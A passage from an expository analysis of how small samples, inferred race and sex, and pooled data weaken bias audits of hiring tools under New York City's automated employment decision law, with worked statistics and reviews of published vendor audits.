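If 11% of the people labeled White are in fact Black, the measured gap is 5.3 points instead of nine and the measured ratio is 0.82, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. The formula applies within one area and assumes that people of the same race in that area do equally well whatever their surname.

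Weighting estimates the size of each group better than thresholding. When Chasalow and colleagues gave every Florida voter the most likely label, they overstated the White share of the electorate by 5.8 points and understated the Black share by 2.2. When they added up the probabilities instead, they understated the White share by 1.4 points and the Black share by 0.8. Thresholding undercounts minority voters because it always counts someone like our applicant, who has a 39% probability of being Black, as White.

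But weighting can shrink a disparity even more than thresholding does. Suppose 100 applicants named Williams live in the Autauga tract, 39 of them Black and 61 White. If 21% of the Black applicants and 30% of the White applicants advance, the rate for the whole group is about 26.5%. Weighting assigns that rate to both races, so the group shows no disparity. The estimate captures only differences between surnames and between places. In the North Carolina data, Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to register as Democrats. Weighting estimated the gap at 24.1 points and thresholding at 32.5.

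Chen and colleagues show that the weighted estimate is correct when, among people with the same name and address, race is unrelated to the outcome. An algorithm that uses only name and address would meet this condition. A résumé screener may not, because it also uses education, experience and wording, which can vary with race among neighbors who share a surname.

### How the error can inflate a disparity

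Wrong labels can exaggerate disparities as well as hide them. Suppose that half of our firm's 40 Black applicants live in mostly Black neighborhoods and advance at 14%, while the other half live in mostly White neighborhoods and advance at 28%. The overall Black rate is 21%, as before. A proxy that relies on addresses labels the first half Black and the second half White. If it makes no other mistakes, the measured ratio is 14 divided by 29.9, or 0.47, when the true ratio is 0.70. The measured gap is too large because the labeling errors now depend on the outcome, and the Black applicants labeled correctly are those who advanced at the lower rate.

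In an example from Chen and colleagues, two neighborhoods have 100 people each. The richer one has 70 people from the advantaged group and 30 from the disadvantaged group, and the poorer one has the reverse. A lender approves everybody in the richer neighborhood and nobody in the poorer one, so the true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the disadvantaged group, a gap of 40 points. Thresholding labels everyone in a neighborhood as a member of its majority group, so the gap appears to be 100 points. Weighting gives the correct gap here because the lender treats neighbors of different races the same.

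In a second example, the lender favors the disadvantaged group within each neighborhood. It approves 80% of that group and 70% of the other in the richer neighborhood, and 30% and 20% in the poorer one. The disadvantaged group's overall approval rate is still ten points lower, because more of its members live in the poorer neighborhood. Thresholding gives an estimate of 46 points for this gap and weighting gives about 18, so weighting can overstate a disparity too.

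Chen and colleagues then used about 17 million American mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, for which lenders had recorded the applicants' race. They predicted race from the census tract alone, because the public data don't include surnames. Thresholding overstated the disparities in approval, and weighting understated them. The main cause, as in our firm's example, was that Black and Hispanic applicants had lower approval rates in tracts where their own group predominated.

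The inflation grew with the cut-off. Raising the cut-off from 50% to 90% also increased the share of applicants without a label from 6.5% to 63%. A low cut-off gave a smaller error, but only because two larger errors happened to offset each other, so an auditor can't rely on a low cut-off elsewhere.

Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, found both effects in one dataset. Regulators often test for discrimination with a regression, which estimates the difference between groups while holding other factors, such as age, constant. Xin and colleagues used records of about 1.85 million North Carolina voters in 100 ZIP codes, who had all reported their race. They matched each voter to the average car insurance premium for a person of the same age and gender in the same ZIP code. They also inferred each voter's race with a version of BISG that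 adds first names, and assigned each voter to the most likely group.

Based on self-reported race, the monthly premium was $2.66 higher for Black voters than for White voters. Xin and colleagues calculated that mixing people from different groups under one label would, by itself, shrink this gap to $1.71. But when they ran the regression on inferred race, the gap was $3.42, almost 30% too large. It was still about 30% too large after they controlled for age, gender and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment. For Hispanic voters, the gap without these controls was slightly too small, at $3.32 instead of $3.55.

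The proxy is more likely to label people Black if they live in a heavily Black ZIP code, so where premiums there are high, the label partly measures location. The design probably makes this effect stronger than it would be in hiring, because every premium is an average for the same hypothetical driver with a clean record and good credit. Premiums therefore differ only by ZIP code, age and gender, so they depend heavily on ZIP code, which the proxy also uses to infer race. The closest equivalent in hiring would be a tool that penalized long commutes.

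An auditor who has only the proxy can't tell which effect is stronger. Xin and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Kallus, Mao and Zhou that proxies alone generally can't determine the exact size of a disparity, only a range of possible values.

### Surnames as an instrument

McCartan and colleagues propose a correction called BIRDiE, short for Bayesian Instrumental Regression for Disparity Estimation. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the outcome among people of the same race in the same place. Surname is then what economists call an instrument, a variable that is related to race and linked to the outcome only through race.

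Two surnames show how the correction works. In the Autauga tract, a person named Williams has a 39% probability of being Black, and a person named Smith has a 17% probability. If Black applicants advance at 21% and White applicants at 30%, the tool will advance about 26.5% of people named Williams and 28.5% of those named Smith. An auditor sees only the last two rates. If surnames matter only through race, the two-point difference between them must come from the 22-point difference in the probability of being Black. Dividing two points by 0.22 gives the true nine-point gap between Black and White applicants. BIRDiE does this for thousands of surnames at once, with a statistical model that keeps the estimated rates between 0% and 100%.

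On a sample of a million North Carolina voters, BIRDiE estimated the gap in Democratic registration at 48.5 points. That is about six points below the true gap of 54.6, but much closer than the estimates from weighting or thresholding. The test suits the method, since surname has little effect on party choice among people of the same race who live in the same place.

Hiring is a harder case because a tool or a recruiter may mark people down for their surnames. Surname then affects the outcome directly and BIRDiE's assumption fails, so an auditor who suspects name-based discrimination shouldn't use BIRDiE to look for it. McCartan and colleagues use hiring to compare the assumptions behind the two methods. BIRDiE's assumption is plausible if a manager reviews anonymous applications, but the weighted estimate is the right one if the manager sees only a name, an address and other details that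 the auditor also has.

A surname can also reveal national origin. If a tool treats applicants of Vietnamese and Indian origin differently, surnames will predict outcomes among Asian applicants. McCartan and colleagues suggest sorting surnames into finer ethnic groups and checking whether the estimate changes. The data can't prove the assumption that surnames don't predict outcomes within a racial group.

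Using addresses to infer race can also bias the estimated disparity if the address itself affects the outcome. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a fallback for cases where this effect is known, which is to infer race from the surname alone. The estimate then approaches the correct value as the data grow, but it is less precise, so the method is poorly suited to a firm with few applicants.

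### What changes at a small firm

Suppose that none of our firm's 340 Black and White applicants had stated their race, and that the firm inferred it. In the North Carolina data of Xin and colleagues, among Black and White voters who received one of those two labels, the proxy labeled 67% of the Black voters and 7% of the White voters as Black. Those error rates would produce roughly this result:

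| | Labeled Black | Labeled White | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black applicants | 27 | 13 | 40 |
| White applicants | 20 | 280 | 300 |
| Total | 47 | 293 | 340 |

Only 57% of the people labeled Black would be Black, compared with 77% in North Carolina. The firm has 7.5 White applicants for every Black one, while the voter data have fewer than three, so even a 7% error rate puts 20 White people into the small group labeled Black. An error rate measured on one population therefore can't simply be applied to another. The firm's actual figures would also depend on where its applicants live, because the proxy would mislabel fewer White applicants and more Black ones in whiter neighborhoods.

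With these errors, a tool whose true ratio is 0.70 would have a measured ratio of 0.84 on average and would usually pass. A z-test would detect the disparity in about 9% of years, compared with 20% if the firm knew every applicant's race. Reaching 80% power would take about 5,700 applicants instead of 1,600, or almost 17 years of data instead of about five.

Chance also affects which people the proxy mislabels. It could easily label 37 or 57 people Black instead of 47. At a platform with millions of users, these random errors cancel out and leave only the systematic ones, but at our firm a single error can change the result. The firm's ratio was 0.83, with 10 of 40 Black applicants advancing. If the proxy had labeled one of those ten White and made no other mistake, the ratio would have been 0.76 and the firm would have failed. An ordinary confidence interval omits this uncertainty because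 it assumes the labels are correct.

BIRDiE needs even more data. To reliably detect the two-point difference between the Smiths and the Williamses, an auditor would need about 8,000 people with each name. Using many surnames at once requires far fewer people, especially when some are as strongly associated with one race as Washington or Yoder, but a firm with 400 applicants may not have two people with the same surname. McCartan and colleagues provide a slower calculation for small samples, so the method can run on the firm's data, but the result would depend mostly on the model's assumptions.

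The firm could measure the proxy's errors by comparing its labels with the answers of the 340 people who stated their race. The CFPB tested its proxy this way on mortgage applicants. The firm would find that about 27 of the 47 people labeled Black were Black, but a 95% confidence interval for that share runs from 43% to 71%. Using this range to correct a measured gap of 4.7 points puts the true gap anywhere from 7 to 12 points, before counting any uncertainty in the selection rates. The correction also assumes that the proxy works equally well on the people who left the question blank.

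A more modest use of BISG seems defensible. The firm can add up the probabilities for the 60 blank forms to estimate how many of those applicants are Black, without assigning a race to any individual. If the sum is about seven, Black and White applicants probably skip the question equally often. If it is 20, the blank forms include half as many Black applicants as the firm has on record, and the published ratio is much less trustworthy. The estimate is rough, since a sum of 20 could easily mean 13 or 27 people, but it can reveal a problem that the answered forms can't.

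### Inferring sex from first names

Auditors infer sex from first names because addresses don't help. The objections to this are mainly ethical. The statistical problem is milder than with race because most names are strongly associated with one sex and the two groups are usually large. If 5% of the labels in each group were wrong, a nine-point gap would shrink to 8.1 points under Chasalow and colleagues' formula.

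In *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements*, Dong and Wang (2026) distinguish between legitimacy and validity, which critics and defenders tend to conflate. A prediction is legitimate if it deserves any authority over the person concerned, and valid if it measures what the researcher wants to measure. Dong and Wang call a gender prediction illegitimate if it restricts people's ability to determine their own gender, and they conclude that every gender prediction does so to some degree.

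Critics raise three kinds of objections to predicting gender. The first is that predictions misgender some people and can help governments and companies police gender. The second is that predictions reinforce norms about how men and women should look or what they should be called. The third is that the labels usually treat gender as fixed and binary, which leaves out nonbinary people.

None of this necessarily makes a group average wrong. Dong and Wang use "imputation" for predictions made only to audit or describe a process, with conclusions about groups instead of individuals. They argue that imputation can validly measure discrimination against women and femininity, which often depends on the gender that others perceive. A résumé screener that marks down applicants called Emily, for example, does so because of the name, however the applicant identifies. Imputation can't measure discrimination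 against transgender and nonbinary people, because the method assumes away the differences that matter. Equal rates for names typical of men and women therefore don't show that a tool treats transgender applicants fairly.

They would allow imputation only when it helps against discrimination in ways no other reasonable method can, and only if the harm is kept as low as possible. An employer can usually ask applicants their race and sex, so our firm would struggle to meet that test for its next hiring round. The case for imputation is stronger for old records, if applicants were never asked.

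Whoever holds the file after an audit could use it for other purposes. Dong and Wang concede that the line between imputation and other prediction is fuzzy, and they note that companies can use BISG to target advertising at individuals, although researchers developed it to study health disparities. A firm that infers its applicants' race or sex should therefore keep only the group totals, and recruiters should never see the individual estimates.

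### New York's ban on inferred data

A firm may not use any of these methods for a bias audit under New York City's law. *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), a set of answers from the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), states that "Imputed or inferred data cannot be used to conduct a bias audit." The city's main page on the law, DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, still refers employers to the document.

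A firm may use test data when its own data are insufficient. The department's only requirement for test data is that the published summary explain why the auditor used them and where they came from. The auditor also decides whether the firm's own data are sufficient, because the department has not defined a "statistically significant" audit.

Insurance regulators have been more willing to accept proxies. Xin and colleagues cite a draft testing framework in Colorado and a circular letter from New York State's insurance regulator as examples of a trend towards allowing insurers to infer race with accepted statistical methods. Insurers have far more records than a small employer, but the North Carolina results show that having more records does not by itself make the result correct.

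The city's ban is reasonable for the ratios that employers publish, since a firm with a true ratio of 0.70 could otherwise publish an inferred 0.84 and pass. But the ban also keeps the audit from using BISG's better evidence about applicants whose race is missing. The firm must publish that 60 applicants are of unknown race, and the audit can't include an estimate that 20 of them are probably Black.

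## What a passed audit shows

Our firm's tool has an impact ratio of 0.83, so it clears the four-fifths rule, and no significance test flags it. The firm can truthfully write on its website that an independent audit found no adverse impact, and many readers will take that to mean that the tool treats Black and White applicants alike. But a tool with a true ratio of 0.70 would also pass the z-test in 76% of years, so a pass is weak evidence of fairness. We can calculate how weak with Bayes' rule.

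### From a pass to a probability

Suppose that, before the audit, there is a 20% chance that the firm's tool has a true ratio of 0.70 and an 80% chance that it is fair. To find the chance that a tool is biased once it has passed, divide the probability that it is biased and passes by the total probability that it passes. The z-test passes 76% of the biased tools and 97.6% of the fair ones:

(0.2 × 0.76) / (0.2 × 0.76 + 0.8 × 0.976) = 0.152 / 0.933 ≈ 16%

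So the audit has lowered the chance of bias from 20% to 16%, or to 17% with the power formula's rougher figure of 80% in place of 76%. The four-fifths rule passes only 32% of the biased tools and 80% of the fair ones:

(0.2 × 0.32) / (0.2 × 0.32 + 0.8 × 0.80) = 0.064 / 0.704 ≈ 9%

A pass under the four-fifths rule is better evidence that a tool is fair than a pass under the z-test, because biased tools fail the four-fifths rule more often. However, fair tools also fail it more often. If 200 of 1,000 firms like ours had biased tools, the z-test would pass 933 firms, including 152 with biased tools. The four-fifths rule would pass 704, including 64 with biased tools, but it would also flag 160 firms whose tools are fair.

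The 20% is an assumption, since nobody has measured how many hiring tools are biased. If half of them were, a pass would leave a 44% chance of bias under the z-test and 29% under the four-fifths rule. The calculation also assumes only two kinds of tool, but real tools vary. Even a tool that advanced Black applicants at half the White rate would pass the z-test in 39% of years. If a group is in Ferrara's no-power zone, every tool passes, so a pass leaves the chance of bias at 20%. A pass in an audit with 80% power would lower it to about 5%.

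### Reversing the burden of proof

The z-test starts from the assumption that the tool is fair and flags it only if the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. In a non-inferiority test, the starting assumption is that the impact ratio is 0.8 or lower, and the tool passes only if the data rule this out. Medical researchers use the same design to show that a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one. Singh and colleagues suggest that companies auditing their own models may want to swap the hypotheses in this way, because the test can then support the conclusion that a model is fair.

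The calculation uses the amount by which the Black selection rate exceeds 80% of the White rate:

D = Black rate − 0.8 × White rate

If the true ratio is exactly 0.8, D is zero. For a fair tool that advances 30% of everyone, D is 0.30 − 0.24, or 0.06. The White applicants' variance counts for only 0.8², or 0.64, of its usual weight. A one-sided test at the 5% level uses 1.64 in place of 1.96, so the number of people needed in each group for 80% power is:

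(1.64 + 0.84)² × (0.21 + 0.64 × 0.21) / 0.06² ≈ 590

With 7.5 White applicants for every Black one, the total is about 3,300 applicants, of whom 390 are Black. Our firm knows the race of 340 applicants a year, so it would need nearly ten years of data. A test at the stricter 2.5% level, which matches the 95% confidence intervals used so far, would take about 4,200 applicants and more than 12 years. These figures also assume the tool is perfectly fair. If its true ratio were 0.95, which few people would object to, the firm would need about 17 years to pass the test at the 5% level.

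With one year's data in which 90 of the 300 White applicants advanced, the tool would pass only if at least 15 of the 40 Black applicants advanced, an impact ratio of 1.25. The firm could therefore show that its tool doesn't disadvantage Black applicants only in a year when the tool seemed to favor them. A fair tool would pass in 19% of years. The table compares the three rules, again assuming a 20% chance before the audit that the tool is biased.

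| Rule | Fair tools that pass | Tools with a true ratio of 0.70 that pass | Chance of bias after a pass | Chance of bias after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z-test | 98% | 76% | 16% | 71% |
| Four-fifths rule | 80% | 32% | 9% | 46% |
| Non-inferiority test | 19% | 1% | 2% | 23% |

A pass on the non-inferiority test would be strong evidence that a tool is unbiased, but a failure raises the chance of bias only from 20% to 23%, because most fair tools also fail. If 10 of its 40 Black applicants advanced, our firm would pass the z-test and fail the non-inferiority test, and both results would be weak evidence about whether its tool is biased.

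### Who should carry it

In *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024) call the two presumptions the optimist's and the pessimist's. They ask whether a model is accurate enough for every group, instead of whether it treats groups equally, but the choice of presumption is the same. When data are scarce, the verdict depends almost entirely on that choice. Suppose a model is right about seven of the ten people in a group. By their formulas, the optimist would certify it as fair if the required accuracy were 94% or lower, because 94% is the highest level the data can't rule out. The pessimist would certify it only if the required accuracy were 46% or lower, because 46% is the level the data establish. If the model were right about 700 people out of 1,000, the two figures would be 72% and 68%.

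A regulator can argue that the firm should carry the burden of proof because it chose the tool and holds the records, while a rejected applicant has no access to either. Presuming that the tool is fair also rewards ignorance, since a firm that never asks applicants their race will never fail a z-test. Himmelreich and colleagues make the same point about their optimist's rule, under which a developer may do better to "look the other way" than to collect more data. When they tested this by training models on growing shares of standard datasets, the optimist's score mostly rose as the data grew, so the bad incentive didn't appear. But the added data also made their models more accurate. Our firm bought a finished tool, so asking more applicants about their race would make any bias easier to detect without improving the tool. Deployers therefore probably do have an incentive not to ask.

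The small firm can reply that, under the pessimist's rule, it would fail four years out of five with a perfectly fair tool. A hospital group using the same tool would pass, so the rule would in effect punish firms for being small. The firm might then drop the tool and have a manager read the 400 résumés. Forty Black applicants are too few to show that the manager is fair either, and New York's law wouldn't require anyone to check. The firm can also point out that American discrimination law starts by requiring the plaintiff to show a disparity.

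Both arguments are good, but they apply to different decisions. A regulator who wants to fine a firm or ban its tool should have to show that a disparity exists, and a firm or vendor that wants to advertise a tool as fair should have to show that it is fair. Our firm could then keep using its tool without proof either way, but couldn't call it unbiased. It would be more reasonable to ask for proof from the vendor, which may have records from hundreds of clients.

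### How large a margin

The result of a non-inferiority test depends heavily on its margin, the largest disparity the auditor is willing to accept. With the margin of 0.8 from the four-fifths rule, a tool could pass even if it rejected nearly one in five of the Black applicants who would have advanced at the White rate. Raising the margin to 0.9 would require about 13,600 applicants, or 40 years of our firm's data. Lowering it to 0.7 would require about 1,450, or a little over four years, but a tool barely better than the biased one in our example could then pass.

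The margin should depend on what happens to the applicants, not on how many records the firm has to support it. In its manual on Title VI, which bans discrimination in federally funded programs, the Justice Department told investigators to consider whether a disparity is "large enough to matter", according to *Testing the Fairness-Accuracy Improvability of Algorithms* (2024).

Anterior, whose software helps health insurers decide whether to cover a treatment, set its margin before testing it. Selvaraj, Mahmoud and Iravane (2026), in *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System*, compared the software's recommendations with nurses' decisions in 7,166 cases. They treated a gap of up to five percentage points in error rates as negligible and concluded that two groups were similar only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the gap was within that margin.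 The error rates were 5.8% for women and 6.3% for men. The interval ran from 1.7 points lower for women to 0.7 points higher, well within the margin.

Still, five points is a wide margin for software that errs in about 6% of cases, because one group's error rate could be almost double another's within that margin. The error rate also combines two mistakes with opposite effects on patients. The software can needlessly send a request to a human reviewer, which may delay the treatment, or it can recommend approval when the nurse would not have. If one group got more needless reviews and another got more mistaken approvals, their error rates could be identical.

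A margin in percentage points works even worse for selection rates. If a tool advances 3% of White applicants and no Black applicants, the gap is three points, so the tool could pass a test with a five-point margin. A margin set as a ratio avoids this problem.

### When a small audit does find a disparity

In our example, 71% of the tools that the z-test flags are biased, so a flag is much better evidence than a pass. But the measured disparity will usually be too large, because the firm's z-test detects a disparity only in years when chance has widened it. When the test flags a tool with a true ratio of 0.70, about five of the 40 Black applicants have advanced on average, a selection rate of 13%. The measured gap then averages 17 points, although the true gap is nine, and the measured ratio is 0.43. When the four-fifths rule flags the same tool, the measured ratio averages 0.58.

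The exaggeration shrinks as power increases. In an audit with 80% power, the average flagged gap would be about ten points.

Suppose our firm measures a ratio of 0.43, complains to the vendor, and receives an "updated" tool that is unchanged. The next year's ratio will probably be closer to 0.70, and the tool will have a three in four chance of passing the z-test, so the firm will think the update worked.

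Sampling error pushes up other fairness scores besides ABROCA. Himmelreich and colleagues quote an earlier finding by Lum, Zhang and Bower that commonly used fairness metrics have the same upward bias.

### What published audits have claimed

When New York City's law took effect in 2023, a headline said that companies would have to prove that their hiring software "isn't sexist or racist". Gerchick and colleagues, who collected the 116 published audits, found vendors and auditors making similarly broad claims. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit apparently didn't say how many applicants were in each group. Another tool's audit used only test data and rated the results green, yellow or red on a dashboard, where all of them were green.

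pymetrics' *Understanding Your Assessment* summarizes a 2025 audit of game-based tests that the company Harver sells to employers. It concludes that the tools are "fair and unbiased". The auditor's report, in the same file, lists certifying that the model is "bias-free" among the things that the audit did not do.

The pymetrics figures support a narrower claim. The lowest ratio for any racial group large enough to be included is 0.914, for 58,958 Asian applicants compared with 16,908 Black applicants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.90 to 0.93, so the data easily rule out a ratio below 0.8. But the summary labels ratios from 0.9 to 1 "No Evidence of Bias", which is wrong here because the five-point gap between the two groups is about 12 standard errors from zero. That is very strong evidence of a difference, though a fairly small one. The vendor could have reported that it found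 a small difference and that the data exclude a large one.

The auditor, BABL AI, also audited a tool from the vendor Eightfold that scores how well candidates match a job. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results* (2023) gives the tool an overall "PASS" and likewise says the audit did not certify it as "bias-free". The pass means the company's testing, governance and risk assessment met the auditor's criteria. If a group's impact ratio falls below 0.8, those criteria require the company to explain why that group is disadvantaged, so a tool could fail the four-fifths rule and still pass. The published tables cover more than 16 million applications but omit those with no declared race or sex.

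A tool may also pass an audit under conditions very different from those in which employers use it. HackerRank, which runs online tests for programmers, has a system that checks webcam images for signs of cheating, such as a candidate leaving the screen. It had no self-reported demographic data on its users, so it tested the system on FairFace, a public collection of photographs of faces. BABL AI's *Summary of Bias Audit Results (HackerRank's Image Analysis System)* (2024) reports a selection rate of 1.000 for every group across 28,000 images, with an overall "PASS". The photographs were presumably chosen because they show a face clearly, so the test may have missed the most likely failure, in which the software overlooks a dark-skinned candidate in a dim room. BABL AI warned in the report that the amount and quality of the data were limited, but did not change its opinion.

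On the UK government's website, BABL AI lists "Pass", "Minor Remediations" and "Fail" as the possible results of an audit. None of these is for cases where there were too few data to tell. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor had failed a tool. The auditor may still have failed some, because vendors have every reason to keep failed audits private, but a reader who sees one of these passes can't tell how hard it was to get.

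In *How Do You Actually Conduct a Bias Audit?*, Brown (2026), the chief executive of BABL AI, explains that vendors often have little or no demographic data and that this is "not disqualifying". He asks clients to document and justify which places, industries and job levels the audit covers. This is sensible advice for meeting the law's requirements, but an applicant who reads "PASS" on an employer's website won't know that the result may be based on so little demographic data.

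Another large auditor, DCI Consulting Group, gives no verdict. Its *New York City Local Law 144 “Bias Audit” for HireVue for Adaptability* (2024) lists the number of applicants in each group, their selection rates and impact ratios, with a dash where there are too few data. The HireVue assessment sorts applicants for internships and graduate jobs into three tiers. The impact ratio for every racial group was at least 0.82 when DCI counted everybody above the bottom tier as selected, but it fell to 0.79 for Asian applicants and 0.77 for applicants of two or more races when only the top tier counted. A pass is even weaker evidence when the audited company can choose the period, the jobs or the threshold.

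Gerchick and colleagues want auditors to state a conclusion, as financial auditors must, but to follow published guidelines in reaching it. For small samples, those guidelines would need a third option besides passing and failing.

### The inconclusive verdict

Selvaraj and colleagues used that option for race. The medical records stated the patient's race in only 920 of the 7,166 cases. Error rates were 6.7% for non-White patients and 7.3% for White patients. The confidence interval for the gap ran from −4.8 to +3.7 points, just inside the five-point margin, so the software passed by that measure alone. But the test had only a 51% chance of detecting a five-point gap, and the interval extended past the margin after they adjusted for differences in the insurers' guidelines and in patients' sex, age or type of insurance. To their credit, they called the evidence on race inconclusive even though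 they were auditing their own employer's product.

*Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access* (Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris, 2026) describes an audit that allows an inconclusive result. The auditor examines one case at a time and, after each, compares how well the data fit a gap above the tolerance with how well they fit a gap within it. The auditor declares a violation if a gap above the tolerance fits at least 16 times better, and compliance if a gap within it fits about five times better, so declaring a violation takes more evidence. If the cases run out before either threshold is reached, the audit is inconclusive.

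They ran this audit 20 times on each of several models that predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, with a tolerance of five points between men and women. Two models had selection rates that differed by 17 points between the sexes, and every run found the violation, after about 200 cases on average. In two comparisons of true positive rates, the gaps were smaller, and many runs were inconclusive even though the auditor could examine up to 3,362 cases: 80% with a gap of 7.5 points and 70% with a gap of 8.2 points. None of those runs wrongly cleared the model. So even an audit with thousands of cases is often inconclusive when the true gap is close to the tolerance.

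With our firm's data and a tolerance of six points, the two explanations fit almost exactly equally well. The auditor could report this without collecting anything new:

| Item | What the report states |
|---|---|
| Applicants | 300 White, 40 Black, 60 of unknown race |
| Advanced | 90 White, 10 Black, 18 of unknown race |
| Impact ratio for Black applicants | 0.83, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 1.46 |
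| Possible range if the 60 had stated their race | 0.36 to 1.83 |
| Smallest disparity the audit would reliably detect | A ratio of about 0.35 |
| Margin, set before the audit | 0.8 |
| Verdict | Inconclusive: the data are compatible with equal treatment and with a ratio well below 0.8 |

New York's rule already requires some of these items, and an auditor could add the others in perhaps an hour. The interval and the range should be kept separate, as they are here, because the interval reflects only chance and the range reflects only missing answers.

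Employers may resist the last line, because "inconclusive" will look bad next to a competitor's "pass", even if the competitor has no more data. The city could remove much of the pressure to report a pass by stating that an inconclusive audit satisfies the duty to audit, and by requiring any employer that publishes a "pass" to also publish the smallest disparity its audit could have detected.

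## Pooling data across employers, jobs and years

Pooling, or combining the records of several employers, jobs or years, is the main remedy for small samples. Our firm would need about five years of applicants to reliably detect a true impact ratio of 0.70. Ten firms of its size that use the same tool would together have that many applicants in just over half a year. With one year's data from all ten firms, 3,000 White and 400 Black applicants, a z-test would detect a ratio of 0.70 about 97% of the time, up from 20% for our firm alone. The pool would also be just large enough for the non-inferiority test, which needs about 3,300 applicants.

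A pooled result describes all ten firms together and may not be true of any one of them. Suppose each firm has 40 Black applicants, and the tool advances 30% of White applicants at every firm and 30% of Black applicants at nine firms, but rejects all the Black applicants at the tenth. In the pooled data, 108 of 400 Black applicants advance, or 27%, and the impact ratio is 0.90. All ten firms could publish that ratio, including the one where the tool advanced no Black applicants.

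### When New York lets a firm use other firms' data

Under the final rule of the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, a bias audit must normally use historical data, meaning records from employers' real use of the tool, and these may come from several employers. A firm may rely on a pooled audit only if it has never used the tool or if it gave the auditor the data from its own use. In one of the rule's examples, an employment agency has used a tool for six months and has too little data for its own audit, so it can hand over that data and rely on the pooled audit. In another, an employer with three years of sufficient data can choose a pooled audit or one based on its own records, but it can't use test data.

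The rule doesn't say how much data a firm must contribute. Our firm could add its 400 applicants to a vendor's pool of several million and meet the condition, though its data would not change any published ratio. According to the DCWP's FAQ, the contributing firms don't have to use the tool for the same type of position. An auditor may also limit the data to certain years or regions, but should explain why. The city's worked example, now in the *Bias Audit* section of the Rules of the City of New York, combines applicants from several employers in one table with no column for employer or job.

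Published audits follow that example. Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that had posted the audit, and in 62% of the audits they couldn't identify which job the employer used the tool for.

Pooling causes a further problem when the tool gives scores. The auditor counts the people who score above the median of the whole pool, but each employer sets its own cut-off. Suppose that Black applicants' scores average a quarter of a standard deviation below White applicants' scores, and that both groups' scores follow bell curves of the same width. The impact ratio is 0.80 at the White median, 0.73 for an employer that advances the top 30% of White applicants, and 0.63 for one that advances the top 10%. The pooled audit would give 0.80 for all of them.

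### How adding jobs together hides a disparity

A tool can favor a group in one job and disfavor it in another, and the two disparities can cancel out. In this table, the ten firms use the tool to fill two jobs:

| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse job | 450 of 1,500 (30%) | 80 of 200 (40%) | 1.33 |
| Office job | 450 of 1,500 (30%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0.67 |
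| Both jobs | 900 of 3,000 (30%) | 120 of 400 (30%) | 1.00 |

Each job's disparity is almost three standard errors from zero, so a z-test would flag both. The disparities cancel out when the jobs are pooled in the bottom row, so the test would flag nothing there. But a Black applicant for the office job isn't helped when the tool favors other Black applicants for the warehouse job.

Pooling can also reverse a disparity that runs in the same direction in every job. This happens when the groups apply for different jobs and some jobs are harder to get than others:

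| | White applicants advanced | Black applicants advanced | Black rate ÷ White rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective job | 200 of 2,000 (10%) | 7 of 100 (7%) | 0.70 |
| Less selective job | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 105 of 300 (35%) | 0.70 |
| Both jobs | 700 of 3,000 (23%) | 112 of 400 (28%) | 1.20 |

The tool disadvantages Black applicants equally in both jobs, but most Black applicants applied for the job that is easier to get, so their overall rate is higher. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A z-test on the bottom row gives a difference of 2.06 standard errors in Black applicants' favor, so the auditor would flag the tool for disadvantaging White applicants. The paradox can also make a fair tool look biased if one group applies mostly for the more selective job.

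The Mantel–Haenszel test, a standard remedy, compares people only within the same job and then adds up the differences across jobs. If race made no difference, about 10 Black applicants would have advanced in the selective job and 140 in the other. The actual numbers were 7 and 105, a total shortfall of about 37 people, or 4.6 standard errors. An auditor can pool ten firms in the same way, comparing applicants only within each firm. This loses almost no statistical power when the firms' applicants have a similar racial mix.

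The Mantel–Haenszel test doesn't help with the first table, because the office job's shortfall and the warehouse's surplus still cancel when the auditor adds them up. The auditor also has to check whether the gap differs between jobs. In that table it clearly does, since the two gaps are 20 points apart, more than four standard errors. A single small firm would usually have too little data to tell.

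### One vendor's 1,746 positions

In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) measured how much pooling hides in practice. They obtained records from pymetrics, which makes game-based hiring tests, of 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. Under their agreement, pymetrics could remove confidential information but could not veto findings.

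Applicants play 12 or 16 short games that measure traits such as willingness to take risks and processing speed. For each client, pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommends those who score above 0.5. The models recommended an average of 58% of applicants per position. Employers seldom consider the others, since a position attracts about 2,400 applications on average.

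Pooled over all positions, the models recommended 58.3% of White applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio of the Black rate to the White rate is 0.90, above the four-fifths threshold, and this result agrees with an earlier analysis that pymetrics published.

Bommasani and colleagues then tested each position separately. They counted adverse impact only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and its selection rate was at least 1.96 standard errors below that of the most selected group in a z-test. Hundreds of tests produce false alarms, so they also applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which is less strict than Bonferroni's. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the smallest with 5% divided by the number of tests, the second smallest with twice that, and so on. This limits the expected share of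 false alarms among the flagged results to 5%.

| Group | Positions tested | Adverse impact before correction | Adverse impact after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 772 | 136 (17.6%) | 82 (10.6%) |
| Asian | 883 | 75 (8.5%) | 47 (5.3%) |
| Hispanic | 748 | 46 (6.1%) | 6 (0.8%) |
| White | 877 | 17 (1.9%) | 4 (0.5%) |

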